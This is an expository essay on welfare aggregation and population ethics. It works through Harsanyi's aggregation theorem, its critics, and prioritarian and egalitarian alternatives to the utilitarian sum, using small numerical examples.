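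The remaining premise, *ex ante Pareto*, connects the two kinds of ranking. It applies the Pareto principle to prospects, which we judge before anyone knows how things will turn out. In 1955, Harsanyi assumed only that two prospects are equally good if they are equally good for everyone. This weaker version allows some perverse rankings, such as one in which a lower total is always better.

### From coins to a sum

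Suppose we want to know the value of having Ann at 4 and Bob at 8. Compare two ways of tossing a fair coin.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| They win together | (4, 8) | (0, 0) |
| They win separately | (4, 0) | (0, 8) |

Ann has an even chance of 4 or 0 in both rows, and Bob has an even chance of 8 or 0. The rows are equally good for each of them, so by the Pareto premise they are equally good overall. The value of each row is the average of its two outcomes, and if we set V(0, 0) to zero, then

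V(4, 8) = V(4, 0) + V(0, 8)

That is the step that brings in addition. To find V(4, 0), recall that a sure 4 is as good for Ann as a 40% chance of 10. Bob is at 0 either way, so V(4, 0) is 0.4 × V(10, 0). Her contribution is therefore proportional to her utility, and so is Bob's. Writing m for the value of one unit of a person's utility, we get

V = m(Ann) × u(Ann) + m(Bob) × u(Bob)

The same reasoning works for any number of people. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, the additive structure comes mostly from the laws of probability, and the Pareto premise lets us replace outcomes that people receive together with outcomes they receive separately.

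The effects neighbours have on one another are not in themselves an objection, because each person's utility should already include them. If Ann hates to win when Bob loses, the 4 in the table is the wrong number for her. A real opponent thinks it better for Ann and Bob to share a fate even if sharing it does nothing for either. If a win puts each of them at 10 and a loss at 0, winning or losing together gives equal outcomes, (10, 10) or (0, 0), while a toss that only one can win always leaves the other far behind. Someone who values equality for its own sake will prefer the toss with a shared result and reject the Pareto premise for prospects.

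### Equal weights

So far, Ann's weight m could be three times Bob's. Equal weights also require anonymity, the condition that it doesn't matter who has which level. Then (10, 0) is as good as (0, 10), so the two weights must be equal.

This works only if Ann's 10 is the same level as Bob's 10, and we can't learn that from how they rank gambles. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) notes that the theorem can't guarantee equal weights unless the utility scales are themselves meaningful. So the premises alone support only a *weighted* utilitarianism. The comparisons between people must come from elsewhere, as they did for the plain sum.

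Harsanyi had another argument for treating people equally, which he first sketched in 1953. He imagined an observer who has an equal chance of being anyone, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances, and held that the better outcome is the one she would choose. In the unequal-pair case, she would choose between 10 for certain and an even chance of 2 or 19, which averages 10.5. If she maximises expected welfare, she takes the gamble, and so chooses the outcome with the larger sum.

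John Rawls put people in a similar position of ignorance but denied that they should assign equal probabilities to the places they might occupy. He thought they would protect themselves against the worst place, which favours (10, 10). Mongin and Pivato object in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* that an observer who sets aside all her own preferences has given up much of what makes her a particular person, so it becomes unclear who is making the judgement.

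### The square root and the coin

The theorem is easiest to understand through a function that conflicts with its assumptions, such as the sum of the square roots of people's welfare. This function scores (8, 8) at about 5.66 and (16, 1) at 5, so it ranks the equal outcome higher even though its total is lower. Suppose Ann and Bob can have either (8, 8) for certain or a fair coin flip between (16, 1) and (1, 16). The flip gives each of them an expected welfare of 8.5, so it is better for both if more expected welfare is better for a person. But the function scores both possible results at 5, so it scores the flip at 5 and ranks it below the certain (8, 8).

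To keep the function, we could apply the square root to each person's expected welfare. The coin then scores 2 × √8.5, or about 5.83, and beats the sure thing. But each of the coin's possible outcomes scores only 5, while (8, 8) scores about 5.66. Whichever way the coin lands, we will wish we had chosen (8, 8), and we know this before we toss it. This change keeps the Pareto premise but gives up expected utility for the overall ranking.

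Ben West (2020) gives a version with smaller numbers in *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*. A coin flip between (2, 0) and (0, 2) gives each person an expected 1, so it is as good as a sure (1, 1). If it doesn't matter who gets the 2, the coin flip is also as good as (2, 0). So (2, 0) is as good as (1, 1), and inequality doesn't matter in itself.

A defender of the square root can probably respond best by restricting the Pareto principle to final outcomes. We already know that the coin will leave either Ann or Bob at 1 when both could have had 8, and on this view that result is worse whoever loses. They agree on the coin only because neither knows who will lose, and once it lands, the loser will wish they had refused. A utilitarian can reply that the winner gains 8 while the loser loses 7, so the coin is still better even with full information. But that reply assumes the sum, so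 it can't persuade anyone who doubts the sum. The two sides still disagree about whether we should respect an agreement that depends on not knowing who will lose.

### What the numbers measure

The coin example also assumed that more expected welfare is always better for a person. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call this *Bernoulli's Hypothesis*, following the philosopher John Broome. Suppose it is false, and a prospect's value for a person is the average of the square roots of the welfare levels. The coin is then worth 2.5 to Ann and to Bob (the average of 4 and 1), and the sure 8 is worth about 2.83. So (8, 8) is better for both of them, the sum of square roots also ranks it higher, and all of Harsanyi's premises hold. His theorem is still true, but the utilities in it are square roots of welfare, and adding them gives the prioritarian's sum.

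Sen pressed this objection, and the economist John Weymark developed it. The sum in the theorem is of numbers that describe how good gambles are for people, while total utilitarians add welfare. Both sets of numbers put the outcomes in the same order for each person, but the premises don't guarantee that the gaps between outcomes are the same in both.

Harsanyi never quite accepted that there was a problem. In 1975 he defended the sum against economists who favoured nonlinear social welfare functions, asking in his article's title whether welfare economists had "a special exemption from Bayesian rationality". Any function that isn't linear in people's utilities will fail in some cases, as the square root did. Sen replied that the functions he had in mind were nonlinear in welfare, not in the theorem's utilities, which he called V-values. Harsanyi answered that anyone who ranks policies by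 the sum of those utilities is a utilitarian, and that refusing to call them welfare is an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Sen imagined being asked what his welfare numbers stood for if nobody could infer them from behaviour, and answered that they reflected his own introspection.

Hilary Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi by questioning whether Sen's numbers exist. Everyone knows what it is for one cubic box to be bigger than another, but "twice as big" could mean twice the width, face area or volume, and someone who needs a precise answer has to choose. Greaves thinks "welfare" was similarly imprecise before decision theory. People knew which lives were better, and could often say roughly by how much, but had not settled what it would mean for one gain to be exactly twice another. Harsanyi's scale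 gives the word a precise meaning, and on that meaning his premises imply (weighted) utilitarianism.

She also considers rival scales, which might count the smallest noticeable steps in happiness or measure whatever in the brain produces it. Either would give definite numbers, but there is little reason to expect equal steps on such a scale to matter equally. A person's preferences between gambles at least measure how much a change matters to that person.

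Greaves's defence makes the utilitarian claim easier to support but less informative. If a sure 10 really is better for a person than an even chance of 2 or 19, then those numbers were wrong. On Harsanyi's scale, 10 lies more than halfway from 2 to 19, so (10, 10) has a higher total than (2, 19). Someone who thinks the unequal pair is worse may therefore have no disagreement with Harsanyi's sum if they would also refuse the gamble for themselves. They do disagree with it if they would take the gamble. The defence also makes surveys harder to use, since a happiness score of 7 need not lie halfway between 5 and 9 on a scale based on gambles.

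Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, answer Sen without redefining welfare. They start with someone who already ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare, and ask whether that ranking can be extended to risky prospects while meeting Harsanyi's premises. They prove that this is possible only if each person's utility is a straight-line function of their welfare. If utility were instead the square root of welfare, the premises would rank welfare levels of (8, 8) above (16, 1), even though (16, 1) has the higher total, 17 against 16.

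A total utilitarian who accepts the premises is thus committed to Bernoulli's Hypothesis, which implies that a sure wellbeing of 8 is as good for you as a coin toss between 16 and 0. Broome finds this implausible at first sight. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk offer some tentative support for the hypothesis. If anonymity is added, the premises require the same attitude to risk for everybody, and risk neutrality has a symmetry that other attitudes lack. This is a reason to consider neutrality first, but hardly a reason to think that caution about one's whole life is a mistake.

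### Diamond's fair coin

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond objected to the premise that the overall ranking follows expected utility. Suppose again that a doctor has one dose, worth 10 to either Ann or Carl. She can give it to Ann, giving (10, 0), give it to Carl, giving (0, 10), or toss a coin. The sum is 10 in every case. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives both patients a chance. This conflicts with expected utility theory, which values the toss at the average value of its two possible outcomes. If (10, 0) and (0, 10) are equally good, the toss is no better than either.

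One reply is that we have left a harm out of Carl's number. If being passed over without a draw makes his life go worse by 1, then handing the dose to Ann leads to (10, -1), a total of 9, while the coin flip totals 10. But Diamond's supporters may say that skipping the draw is unfair even if Carl never learns of it and loses nothing by it, which is a claim about the function that combines people's welfare.

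Their view has an awkward consequence, though. Suppose the doctor tosses the coin and Ann wins. If a toss is always better than a certainty, the doctor should toss again instead of giving Ann the dose, and should keep tossing without ever treating anyone. The natural and sensible response is that Carl has already had his chance. But then Ann's getting the dose after a toss is a different outcome from her getting it without one, even if everyone's welfare is the same in both. Once we distinguish these outcomes, expected utility theory can rank the toss higher, and Diamond's supporters have to give up the Pareto premise instead.

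### When people disagree about the odds

Ann and Bob agree that a fair coin lands heads half the time, but they may disagree about the weather. Suppose Ann thinks rain tomorrow is 90% likely and Bob thinks it is 10% likely. They could each have 8 for certain, or take a bet that gives Ann 12 and Bob 1 if it rains, and Ann 1 and Bob 12 if it doesn't. By their own estimates, each expects 10.9 from the bet, so both want it. Yet their total with the bet is 13 whatever the weather, compared with 16 without it.

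Here it is the plain sum that overrules everyone. Mongin and Pivato explain that the conflict is general. If two people differ both in their utilities and in their probabilities, no overall ranking can follow expected utility and also respect all their agreements. (The proof needs only the mild extra condition that they rank at least one pair of options the same way.)

The usual reply is that we should defer to people's tastes but not to their factual mistakes. Ann and Bob can't both be right about the rain, so we may ignore an agreement that exists only because at least one of them is wrong. The theorem still holds if we apply the Pareto premise only where people share the same probabilities. In some of the more recent results that *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) surveys, society instead forms its own probabilities as weighted averages of individual ones.

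The restriction is reasonable, but accepting it concedes something to the defenders of the square root, who also wanted to discount an agreement because of what the parties didn't know. The cases differ, though, because with a fair coin neither Ann nor Bob has made a mistake.

### When Bob copies Ann

In one extreme case, interpersonal effects do prevent the theorem from fixing a unique set of weights. Suppose Bob is so devoted to Ann that his utility always equals hers. The possible outcomes are then (10, 10), (4, 4) and so on, and many different weights give the same ranking. We could give Ann and Bob a weight of 1 each, or give Ann 2 and Bob 0, or Ann 3 and Bob -1. With any of these weights, (10, 10) has a value of 20.

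The choice of weights would matter if Ann's and Bob's welfare ever differed. With equal weights, (9, 9) beats (12, 4) by 18 to 16, but with weights of 2 and 0, (12, 4) wins by 24 to 18. Anonymity doesn't settle the weights as long as Bob's welfare always matches Ann's, because swapping two identical numbers changes nothing.

Assuming that any combination of individual utilities is possible rules this out. *Measure of Morality* (2025) lists that assumption as a separate condition. Harsanyi relied on it in 1955 without stating it, and made it explicit only in 1992, after the philosopher Michael Resnik had noticed the gap. The derivation above used it too, since (4, 0) and (0, 8) can't occur if Bob's utility always matches Ann's. A version of the theorem holds without the assumption, but the weights are then no longer unique.

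Ordinary sympathy doesn't cause the problem. Suppose Ann and Bob each gain 0.2 of the other's final welfare, and we want Ann at 10 and Bob at 0. Ann then needs private welfare of 10 and Bob needs -2, because her welfare adds 2 to his. Any other pair of levels is also possible if private welfare can vary freely. According to Mongin and Pivato, the weights are unique exactly when people's utilities are independent, which roughly means that we can't calculate one person's utility by multiplying each other person's utility by a fixed number and adding the results.

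Gustafsson and Kowalczyk regard the assumption as harmless even for devoted couples, because ethics can consider cases that are merely logically possible. We can imagine Bob falling out of love and ask how much his life would count then. This seems right, because the weights are supposed to measure how much a person's welfare matters, and that shouldn't depend on how often it happens to match someone else's.

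### People who might never exist

Harsanyi's theorem compares prospects for a fixed set of people, so it doesn't apply to the large-population case, where the total and the average rank the populations differently. West's post originally presented the theorem as an argument for *total* utilitarianism, but one commenter pointed out that Harsanyi himself preferred the average when populations differ in size. His impartial observer may explain this preference. If she has an equal chance of being anyone who exists, her expected welfare is 10 in the small population and 0.1 in the large one.

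McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, extend the approach to populations of different sizes, and need less to do it. They start from a single ranking of prospects for an individual, the same for everyone, and don't assume that it follows expected utility theory. They then connect it to the overall ranking with three premises:

| Premise | What it means |
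|---|---|
| Anteriority | The value of a lottery depends only on the prospect that each person faces |
| Reduction to prospects | If everyone faces the same prospect and is sure to share the same fate, what is better for each is better overall |
| Two-stage anonymity | Swapping people's places in one branch of a lottery makes it neither better nor worse |

For a fixed population, these premises leave exactly one overall ranking. One outcome is better than another when the individual ranking places an equal chance of having each person's life in the first above the same chance in the second. If the individual ranking follows expected utility theory, the overall ranking goes by the expected sum of people's utilities. The premises also rule out Diamond's view, although they don't include independence, because two-stage anonymity makes a coin flip between (10, 0) and (0, 10) as good as (10, 0)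 for certain.

Without expected utility, the result need not be a sum. McCarthy and colleagues describe a cautious individual ranking that squares the probability of doing at least as well as each level. Applied to four people, it puts (1, 1, 1, 1) above (5, 0, 1, 1), with scores of 1 and about 0.81. It also puts (5, 0, 0, 0) above (1, 1, 0, 0), with scores of about 0.31 and 0.25. In each comparison, the last two people have the same welfare in both options, yet changing their welfare from 1 to 0 reverses the order. So a non-additive function can satisfy these three premises, and someone who rejects independence for individual gambles has a principled way to reach one.

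To compare populations of different sizes, McCarthy and colleagues count non-existence as a possible outcome for a possible person. They also require that mixing the same chance of non-existence into two prospects doesn't change their order. If there are 2,000 possible people in the large-population case, the option with ten happy lives gives each of them a 0.5% chance of living at 10 and a 99.5% chance of never existing. Under the other option, each is certain to live at 0.1.

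| How the individual ranking treats non-existence | Ten people at 10 | 2,000 people at 0.1 | Resulting view |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good as welfare 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | Total utilitarianism |
| As good as welfare 1 | 1.045 | 0.1 | Critical-level utilitarianism |
| Left out, so that only welfare if one exists matters | 10 | 0.1 | Average utilitarianism |

If we require the individual ranking to follow expected utility throughout, the last row is ruled out, because leaving non-existence out of the calculation violates independence. The first two rows remain, and choosing between them means choosing a critical level, which arguments about risk don't settle. It may not make sense to say that existing is better for someone than never existing, so McCarthy and colleagues suggest reading the individual ranking as a ranking of worlds with at most one person in them.

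### Getting by with less

Some ways of combining people's welfare can rank one gamble above another that is better for everyone, whatever their attitude to risk. One example is the rule that ranks outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off person. Suppose one fair coin toss gives two people welfare levels of (10, 10) or (0, 0), and another gives them (11, 1) or (1, 11). The second toss is better for each person, because it gives them 11 or 1 instead of 10 or 0. But the expected welfare of the worst-off person is 5 in the first toss and 1 in the second, so the rule ranks the first higher. The plain sum and the sum of square roots both rank the second higher.

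Here, one prospect *dominates* another if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of welfare and a better chance of reaching some. In 2023, Gustafsson, Dean Spears and Stéphane Zuber derived an expected sum of utilities from weak dominance principles, without assuming that the overall ranking follows expected utility theory. They assumed instead that a prospect is better if it turns out better however the uncertainty is resolved, which few critics will want to deny. But the sum of square roots also satisfies principles of this kind, so Sen's question about how utility relates to welfare is still open.

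Harsanyi's argument also works without completeness, the assumption that any two options can be ranked. Becoming a musician may be neither better nor worse for Ann than becoming a doctor, without the two lives being equally good. *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences* represents people like Ann with sets of utility functions and derives a set of sums instead of one. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) drops continuity too and still derives expected total utility, although the utilities may then have to be lists of numbers instead of single numbers.

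None of these results answers critics who object to adding up different people's gains at all. The philosophers John Taurek and T. M. Scanlon hold that a combined gain isn't a gain to anybody, so it can't justify one person's loss. Gustafsson (2021), in *Utilitarianism without Moral Aggregation*, shows how to reach every utilitarian verdict about a fixed population without comparing totals. The unequal-pair case takes four steps:

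1. (8, 0) is as good as (0, 8), because only the names have changed.
2. (10, 10) is as good as (2, 18). Ann's stake in this choice is 8 and Bob's is 8 the other way, exactly as in step 1, and Gustafsson assumes that if each person stands to gain or lose the same amounts in two choices, the options in one are equally good if the options in the other are.
3. (2, 19) is better than (2, 18), because it is better for Bob and no worse for Ann.
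4. So (2, 19) is better than (10, 10).

Each step of the argument compares one person's welfare across two outcomes, or one person's loss with another person's equal gain. The argument doesn't require probabilities or assume that every pair of outcomes is comparable. It shows that Taurek and Scanlon can't dismiss utilitarian verdicts merely because utilitarians usually justify them with totals.

Egalitarians have a clear objection here, which Gustafsson anticipates. In both moves, one person loses 8 and the other gains 8. But moving from (8, 0) to (0, 8) leaves the gap between Ann and Bob unchanged, while moving from (10, 10) to (2, 18) opens a gap of 16 where there was none.

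## Functions that respond to inequality

Egalitarians who object to the move from (10, 10) to (2, 19) need a function that ranks (10, 10) higher, and at least four kinds of function do.

| Function | Value of an outcome | Additive? |
|---|---|---|
| Square root | √w1 + √w2 + ... + √wn | Yes |
| Product | w1 × w2 × ... × wn | Yes, once we take logarithms |
| Gap penalty | Tot - a × MD × n | No |
| Leximin | No single number: compare the worst-off people, then the next worst-off, and so on | No |

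The gap penalty function values a population at Tot − a × n × MD, where Tot is total welfare, n is the number of people, MD is the average gap between two people's welfare, and a sets how much gaps matter. The average includes pairing each person with themselves, so for two people MD is half the gap between them and n × MD is the whole gap. With a = 1/4, welfare levels of (2, 19) score 21 − 17/4 = 16.75, while (10, 10) scores 20.

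The square root is one of many prioritarian functions. Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995) uses altitude to explain the prioritarian's concern for the worse off. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Similarly, a prioritarian thinks that helping someone at 2 is urgent because 2 is low, whether or not anyone else is at 19. An egalitarian in Parfit's sense thinks it is bad in itself that some people are worse off than others, and the gap penalty expresses that view directly.

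The gap penalty isn't separable because it depends on the differences between people's welfare. With a = 1/4, (5, 5) scores 10 and (3, 8) scores 9.75. If we add a third person, Dora, who is at 20 in both options, the scores become 25 and about 25.33, so the order reverses even though the choice doesn't affect her.

Ranking outcomes by the product of everyone's welfare is the same as ranking them by an additive function with f(w) = log w, provided everyone's welfare is positive. This is because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and a larger number has a larger logarithm. Since the logarithm rises more and more slowly as welfare increases, ranking by the product is a form of prioritarianism.

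Here are the scores in three of the four small cases, with a = 1/4 and the worst-off person's welfare used in place of leximin.

| Case | Sum | Square root | Product | Gap penalty | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 10) against (4, 8) | 14, 12 | 5.16, 4.83 | 40, 32 | 12.5, 11 | 4, 4 |
| (10, 10) against (2, 19) | 20, 21 | 6.32, 5.77 | 100, 38 | 20, 16.75 | 10, 2 |
| 10 people at 10 against 2,000 at 0.1 | 100, 200 | 32, 632 | 10^10, 10^-2000 | 100, 200 | 10, 0.1 |

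### Bob's grief counts for less

In the sad-neighbour case, all of these functions give the neighbour's sadness less weight than the sum does, though someone who thinks the sum neglects it might hope for more. Ann's misfortune takes the outcome from (10, 10) to (4, 10), and Bob's grief then takes it to (4, 8). Each function has its own units, so we can't compare drops in value across rows, but within each row we can compare the drop from Bob's grief with the drop from Ann's misfortune.

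| Function | Cost of Ann's misfortune | Cost of Bob's grief | Grief as a share of the misfortune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| Square root | 1.16 | 0.33 | 29% |
| Product (in logarithms) | 0.92 | 0.22 | 24% |
| Gap penalty, a = 1/4 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 20% |
| Welfare of the worst-off | 6 | 0 | 0% |

This is because Bob is better off than Ann. Under the square root and the product, a loss lowers the total less when it falls on someone at 10 than on someone at 4. Under the gap penalty, Bob's grief narrows the gap between him and Ann, so the penalty falls from 1.5 to 1, which offsets a quarter of his loss.

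Leximin does rank (4, 10) above (4, 8), because it compares Bob's levels when Ann's are tied. But suppose Ann has a thousand neighbours, and we can either raise her from 4 to 4.01 or spare each neighbour a fall from 10 to 8. Leximin requires us to help Ann, even though she gains only a hundredth of a unit and her neighbours lose a total of 2,000 units to grief.

Grief counts for more if the grieving person is the worse off of the two. If Bob had started at 3 and fallen to 1, his loss of 2 would have lowered the gap-penalty score by 2.5. In either case, the functions respond to how well off he is, not to the fact that he is sad about Ann. A toothache that took him from 10 to 8 would change every score by the same amount as his grief. These functions therefore don't support critics who think that shared sadness is worse than its effect on each person.

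### Barely good lives under the square root

In the large-population case, the 2,000 people have the higher total, by 200 to 100 under the sum and by 632 to 32 under the square root. One life at 10 is worth a hundred lives at 0.1 under the sum, but only ten under the square root. A hundred people at 0.1 are therefore enough to match the ten happy people under the square root, while a thousand are needed under the sum.

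This happens because the square root rises steeply near zero. That protects people who have little, which is the function's appeal in the unequal-pair case, but it also assigns a lot of value to the first small amount of welfare in a new life. The gap penalty gives the same scores as the sum, because neither population contains any inequality. Concern for the worse off therefore can't fix both problems for people who dislike the sum's rankings in the unequal-pair and large-population cases. A prioritarian can subtract f(c) for each person, where c is a critical level. With c = 1, the ten happy people score about 21.6 and the 2,000 others about -1,368.

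Comparing populations only by their worst-off members gives the verdict many people want, since 10 is higher than 0.1. But it also implies that adding an eleventh person at 9 to the ten people at 10 makes things worse.

### The critical level hidden in the product

The product also seems to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, since 10^10 is far larger than 10^-2000. This is because the product has a critical level of 1, although nobody chose that level. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum in which a person at exactly 1 contributes 0. Adding that person therefore leaves the product unchanged, while adding a person at 0.1 divides it by ten.

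That level depends on the unit of welfare. If we measure everyone's welfare in units a hundred times smaller, the ten happy people have a welfare of 1,000 each and the 2,000 others have 10 each. The products become 10^30 and 10^2000, so the larger population ranks higher, although nobody's life has changed. To avoid this, defenders of the product would have to name a critical level c and add up log(w / c).

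The product's main attraction is that, for a fixed set of people, its ranking of outcomes doesn't depend on the unit used for each person. Doubling the first person's numbers changed the sums from 20 and 21 to 30 and 23, reversing their order. The products change from 100 and 38 to 200 and 76, so their order stays the same. The cognitive scientist Louis Narens and the philosopher Brian Skyrms recommend multiplying for this reason in their book *The Pursuit of Happiness*. They hold that there is no fact, beyond convention, about how one person's units of pleasure compare with another's.

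Browning and Veit (2021) describe the drawbacks of using the product in *Does utilitarianism need a rethink?*, a review of the book. The product can't handle a mixture of good and bad lives. Two people at -10 have a product of 100, the same as two people at 10, and one person at exactly 0 makes the product 0 however well everyone else is doing. Narens and Skyrms concede that they see "no obvious way to combine group pleasure and pain". Their method also doesn't allow comparisons between different groups of people. Browning and Veit also doubt its premise, because people's similar bodies and shared evolutionary history could give us evidence about how intense one person's pleasure is compared with another's. If so, we can add pleasures instead of multiplying them.

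The product also needs a real zero, even for a fixed population. If we add 100 to everyone's number in both pairs, the product is 12,100 for the equal pair and 12,138 for the unequal one, so its ranking reverses. The sum's ranking stays the same. We can't settle the zero by convention. Nebel points out that calling the freezing point of water zero doesn't make it the absence of temperature.

Some people like multiplying utilities instead of adding them because the product encourages sharing. Suppose that a kilo of some good is worth 1 to Ann and 2 to Bob, and smaller amounts are worth proportionally less. The sum is highest when Bob gets the whole kilo, while the product is highest when they get half each. The forum post *Total utilitarianism is fine* replies that such examples rely on intuitions about real goods. People usually value each additional kilo of a real good less than the last,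 so the sum tends to favour sharing too. The post also argues that if Ann and Bob want the division to be fair, their numbers should already reflect that.

### One formula with two readings

The post's last point suggests that inequality might belong in people's welfare and not in the function that combines it. The two can be hard to tell apart, as a well-known formula from economics shows. In 1973, Sen proposed measuring a country's welfare as its average income multiplied by 1 minus the Gini coefficient. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same income, to nearly 1, when one person in a large population has all of it. It equals the average gap between two people's incomes divided by twice the average income.

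Suppose that Ann's income is 2 and Bob's is 19. The average gap is 8.5 and the average income is 10.5, so the Gini coefficient is 8.5 / 21, or about 0.405. If we multiply Sen's measure by the number of people, to get a total, we have

n × mean × (1 - Gini) = 2 × 10.5 × 0.595 = 12.5

This is the gap penalty with a = 1/2, applied to incomes.

Yitzhaki (1979), in *Relative Deprivation and the Gini Coefficient*, connected the formula to the sociologist W. G. Runciman's theory that people feel deprived when others have something they want and could have had, and feel more deprived the more people have it. In a simple model of this, each person's welfare is their income minus their average shortfall from everyone in the group, where the shortfall from anyone who earns less is zero. Ann earns 17 less than Bob, which averages to 8.5 over the two of them, so her welfare is her income of 2 minus 8.5,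 or -6.5. Bob has no shortfall, so his welfare is his income of 19. The sum of their welfare is 12.5 again.

The two totals agree for any list of incomes. To prove this, let S be the sum of all the gaps, counting each pair of people once.

1. Each gap lowers the welfare of only one person, the one with the lower income, and it lowers it by the gap divided by n. Everyone's losses therefore sum to S / n.
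2. MD averages over n² pairings, and each gap appears in two of them, once from each side. So MD = 2S / n².
3. The Gini coefficient is MD / (2 × mean), which is S / (n² × mean).
4. Multiplying by n × mean gives n × mean × Gini = S / n, which is exactly the sum of everyone's losses.

Total income is n × mean, so subtracting the losses leaves n × mean × (1 - Gini).

A total utilitarian can therefore read the formula as a sum of welfare that includes the effects of envy, while an egalitarian can read it as a non-additive function of income, in which nobody feels envy and inequality is bad in itself. If envy took exactly this form, both would rank every distribution of income the same way.

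Stark and Budzinski (2021), in *A Social-Psychological Reconstruction of Amartya Sen's Measures of Inequality and Social Welfare*, favour the first reading. On their account, inequality lowers Sen's measure because falling behind others is stressful, not because of an aversion to inequality as such. They trace the idea to Sen, who suggested in 1973 that whenever we compare two people, we can imagine the poorer one being somewhat depressed to learn of the gap.

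The formula doesn't even determine whose welfare is reduced by inequality. Yitzhaki's own measure of satisfaction is the average income minus a person's average shortfall. On this measure Ann's welfare equals her income of 2, while Bob's income of 19 gives him only the average, 10.5, so the total is again 12.5. A prioritarian who applied the square root to these welfare levels would need to know which version is true, although a total utilitarian wouldn't.

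Stark and Budzinski also prove that a small rise in anyone's income raises Sen's measure. Another unit of income adds 1.5 to the total if it goes to Ann and 0.5 if it goes to Bob. With n people, an extra unit for the richest adds only 1/n, because each of the others loses 1/n from envy. In a country of a million people, envy would cancel all but a millionth of the gain. Luttmer's study found that people report less happiness when their neighbours earn more, but envy on this scale is hard to believe, because most of a country's residents will never hear about one rich person's pay rise. An egalitarian who reads the formula as a function that responds to inequality, not as a sum that includes envy, doesn't need to assume that they hear about it.

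### The divided world

We need a case with inequality but no envy to separate the two readings. Parfit imagined a world whose two halves don't know of each other, perhaps because nobody has crossed the Atlantic yet. In one version, half the people are at 100 and half are at 200. In the other, everyone is at 140.

Nobody in the unequal version feels poor compared with the other half, so the average stays at 150 and the plain sum ranks this version higher. The gap penalty applies whether or not people know about the gap. The average gap is 50, so the score per person is 150 - 50a, which is below 140 whenever a is more than 1/5. The score is 137.5 with a = 1/4 and 125 with Sen's a = 1/2.

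People who think the unequal version is better may have objected to inequality only because of its effects, such as envy and conflict. Parfit considers whether they could still hold that inequality is bad in itself, but only between groups in contact. He finds this coherent but implausible, because it would be a strange coincidence if inequality were bad in itself only where it also has its usual bad effects.

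Those who think the equal version is better don't have to care about inequality in itself. They may instead give priority to the half at 100 because those people are badly off, but the ranking depends on how much priority they give. The square root ranks the unequal version higher, by about 12.07 to 11.83 per person, and so does the product, since 100 × 200 is 20,000 and 140 × 140 is 19,600. A prioritarian would need a more sharply curved function, such as f(w) = -1/w, to rank the equal version higher.

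The two readings are also easy to combine by accident. Suppose envy has lowered Ann's welfare to -6.5, and we then apply Sen's penalty to the welfare levels (-6.5, 19). The penalty is half the gap of 25.5, or 12.75, so the score is 12.5 - 12.75 = -0.25. Two people with a combined income of 21 then score worse than two people with no income, who score 0.

One can consistently believe both that envy hurts people and that inequality is bad in itself. Parfit notes that someone who believes both will think inequality worse than someone who believes only one. But we should then set the extra penalty for inequality itself by considering cases like the divided world, where envy can't play a part. If we set it by imagining how it feels to be poor among rich people, we count that feeling twice.

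### Levelling down

If inequality is bad in itself, then removing it makes things better in one way, however it happens. Suppose some people are blind and a disaster blinds everyone else. There is now less inequality, but nobody has gained anything. Many people find it absurd that this would be an improvement in any respect. Parfit calls this the *Levelling Down Objection*.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale with Ann and her neighbor Bob. Bob's grief narrows the gap between them from 6 to 4, so anyone who accepts the gap penalty must say that his grief has made things better in one way.

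Egalitarians needn't say that Bob's grief makes things better overall. With a = 1/4, it still lowers the score from 12.5 to 11. In general, a loss to one person never raises the score if a is at most 1/2, however many people there are. With larger values, it sometimes does. If a were 1.5, Bob's grief would raise the score from 5 for (4, 10) to 6 for (4, 8), and so count as an improvement overall.

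Some moderate egalitarians think a theory only needs to get the overall verdict right. Parfit (2012) disagreed, because a theory also makes claims about which facts can make an outcome better, and we should reject it if those claims are implausible. Egalitarians can reply that their claims aren't implausible. Larry Temkin accepts that a world where only some people are blind is in some respect worse than one where everyone is, but he doesn't think we should blind anybody, since equality isn't all that matters. *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* argues that the objection is much less damaging than many philosophers have believed.

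The disagreement is about whether something can be good in any respect without being good for someone. People who agree with Moore that a whole can have value beyond that of its parts already accept that it can. They may still doubt that equality between the sad and the blind is a good example. Someone who finds this kind of value mysterious should prefer a prioritarian function, since none of its terms increases when Bob's welfare falls.

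Prioritarians avoid the objection because they see nothing wrong with inequality as such. Parfit describes another way to avoid it, by treating equality as a matter of how we should act. On this view the worse off may have a claim to be raised to other people's level, but not to have others brought down to theirs. This seems a sensible view of what people owe each other, but it doesn't rank outcomes, so it gives us no function to replace the sum. It also gives no grounds for objecting to the divided world, where nobody has treated anyone unfairly.

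### Small gaps and enormous gains

So far we have picked the square root and a = 1/4 only because they make the arithmetic easy. Parfit thought prioritarians have to use their judgement to decide how much priority to give the worse off. Nebel and Stefánsson (2022), in *Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution*, show that seemingly harmless judgements about small stakes can commit us to extreme judgements about large ones.

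Suppose a prioritarian thinks that two people at the same level are better off left there than moved to half a unit lower and one unit higher, whatever the starting level. So (100, 100) is better than (99.5, 101), which means that

f(101) - f(100) < f(100) - f(99.5)

In the same way, (101, 101) is better than (100.5, 102), so the step from 101 to 102 is worth less than the half step from 100.5 to 101. Because f rises more and more slowly, that half step is worth at most half as much as the full step from 100 to 101. The second unit above 100 is therefore worth less than half as much as the first. By the same argument, the third is worth less than half as much as the second, and so on.

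Together, all the units above 100 are then worth less than twice the first one, however many there are, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... is 2. The first one is worth less than the half unit from 99.5 to 100, so all of them together are worth less than the whole unit from 99 to 100. Our prioritarian must therefore prefer (100, 100) to an outcome in which one person drops to 99 and the other gains a trillion units.

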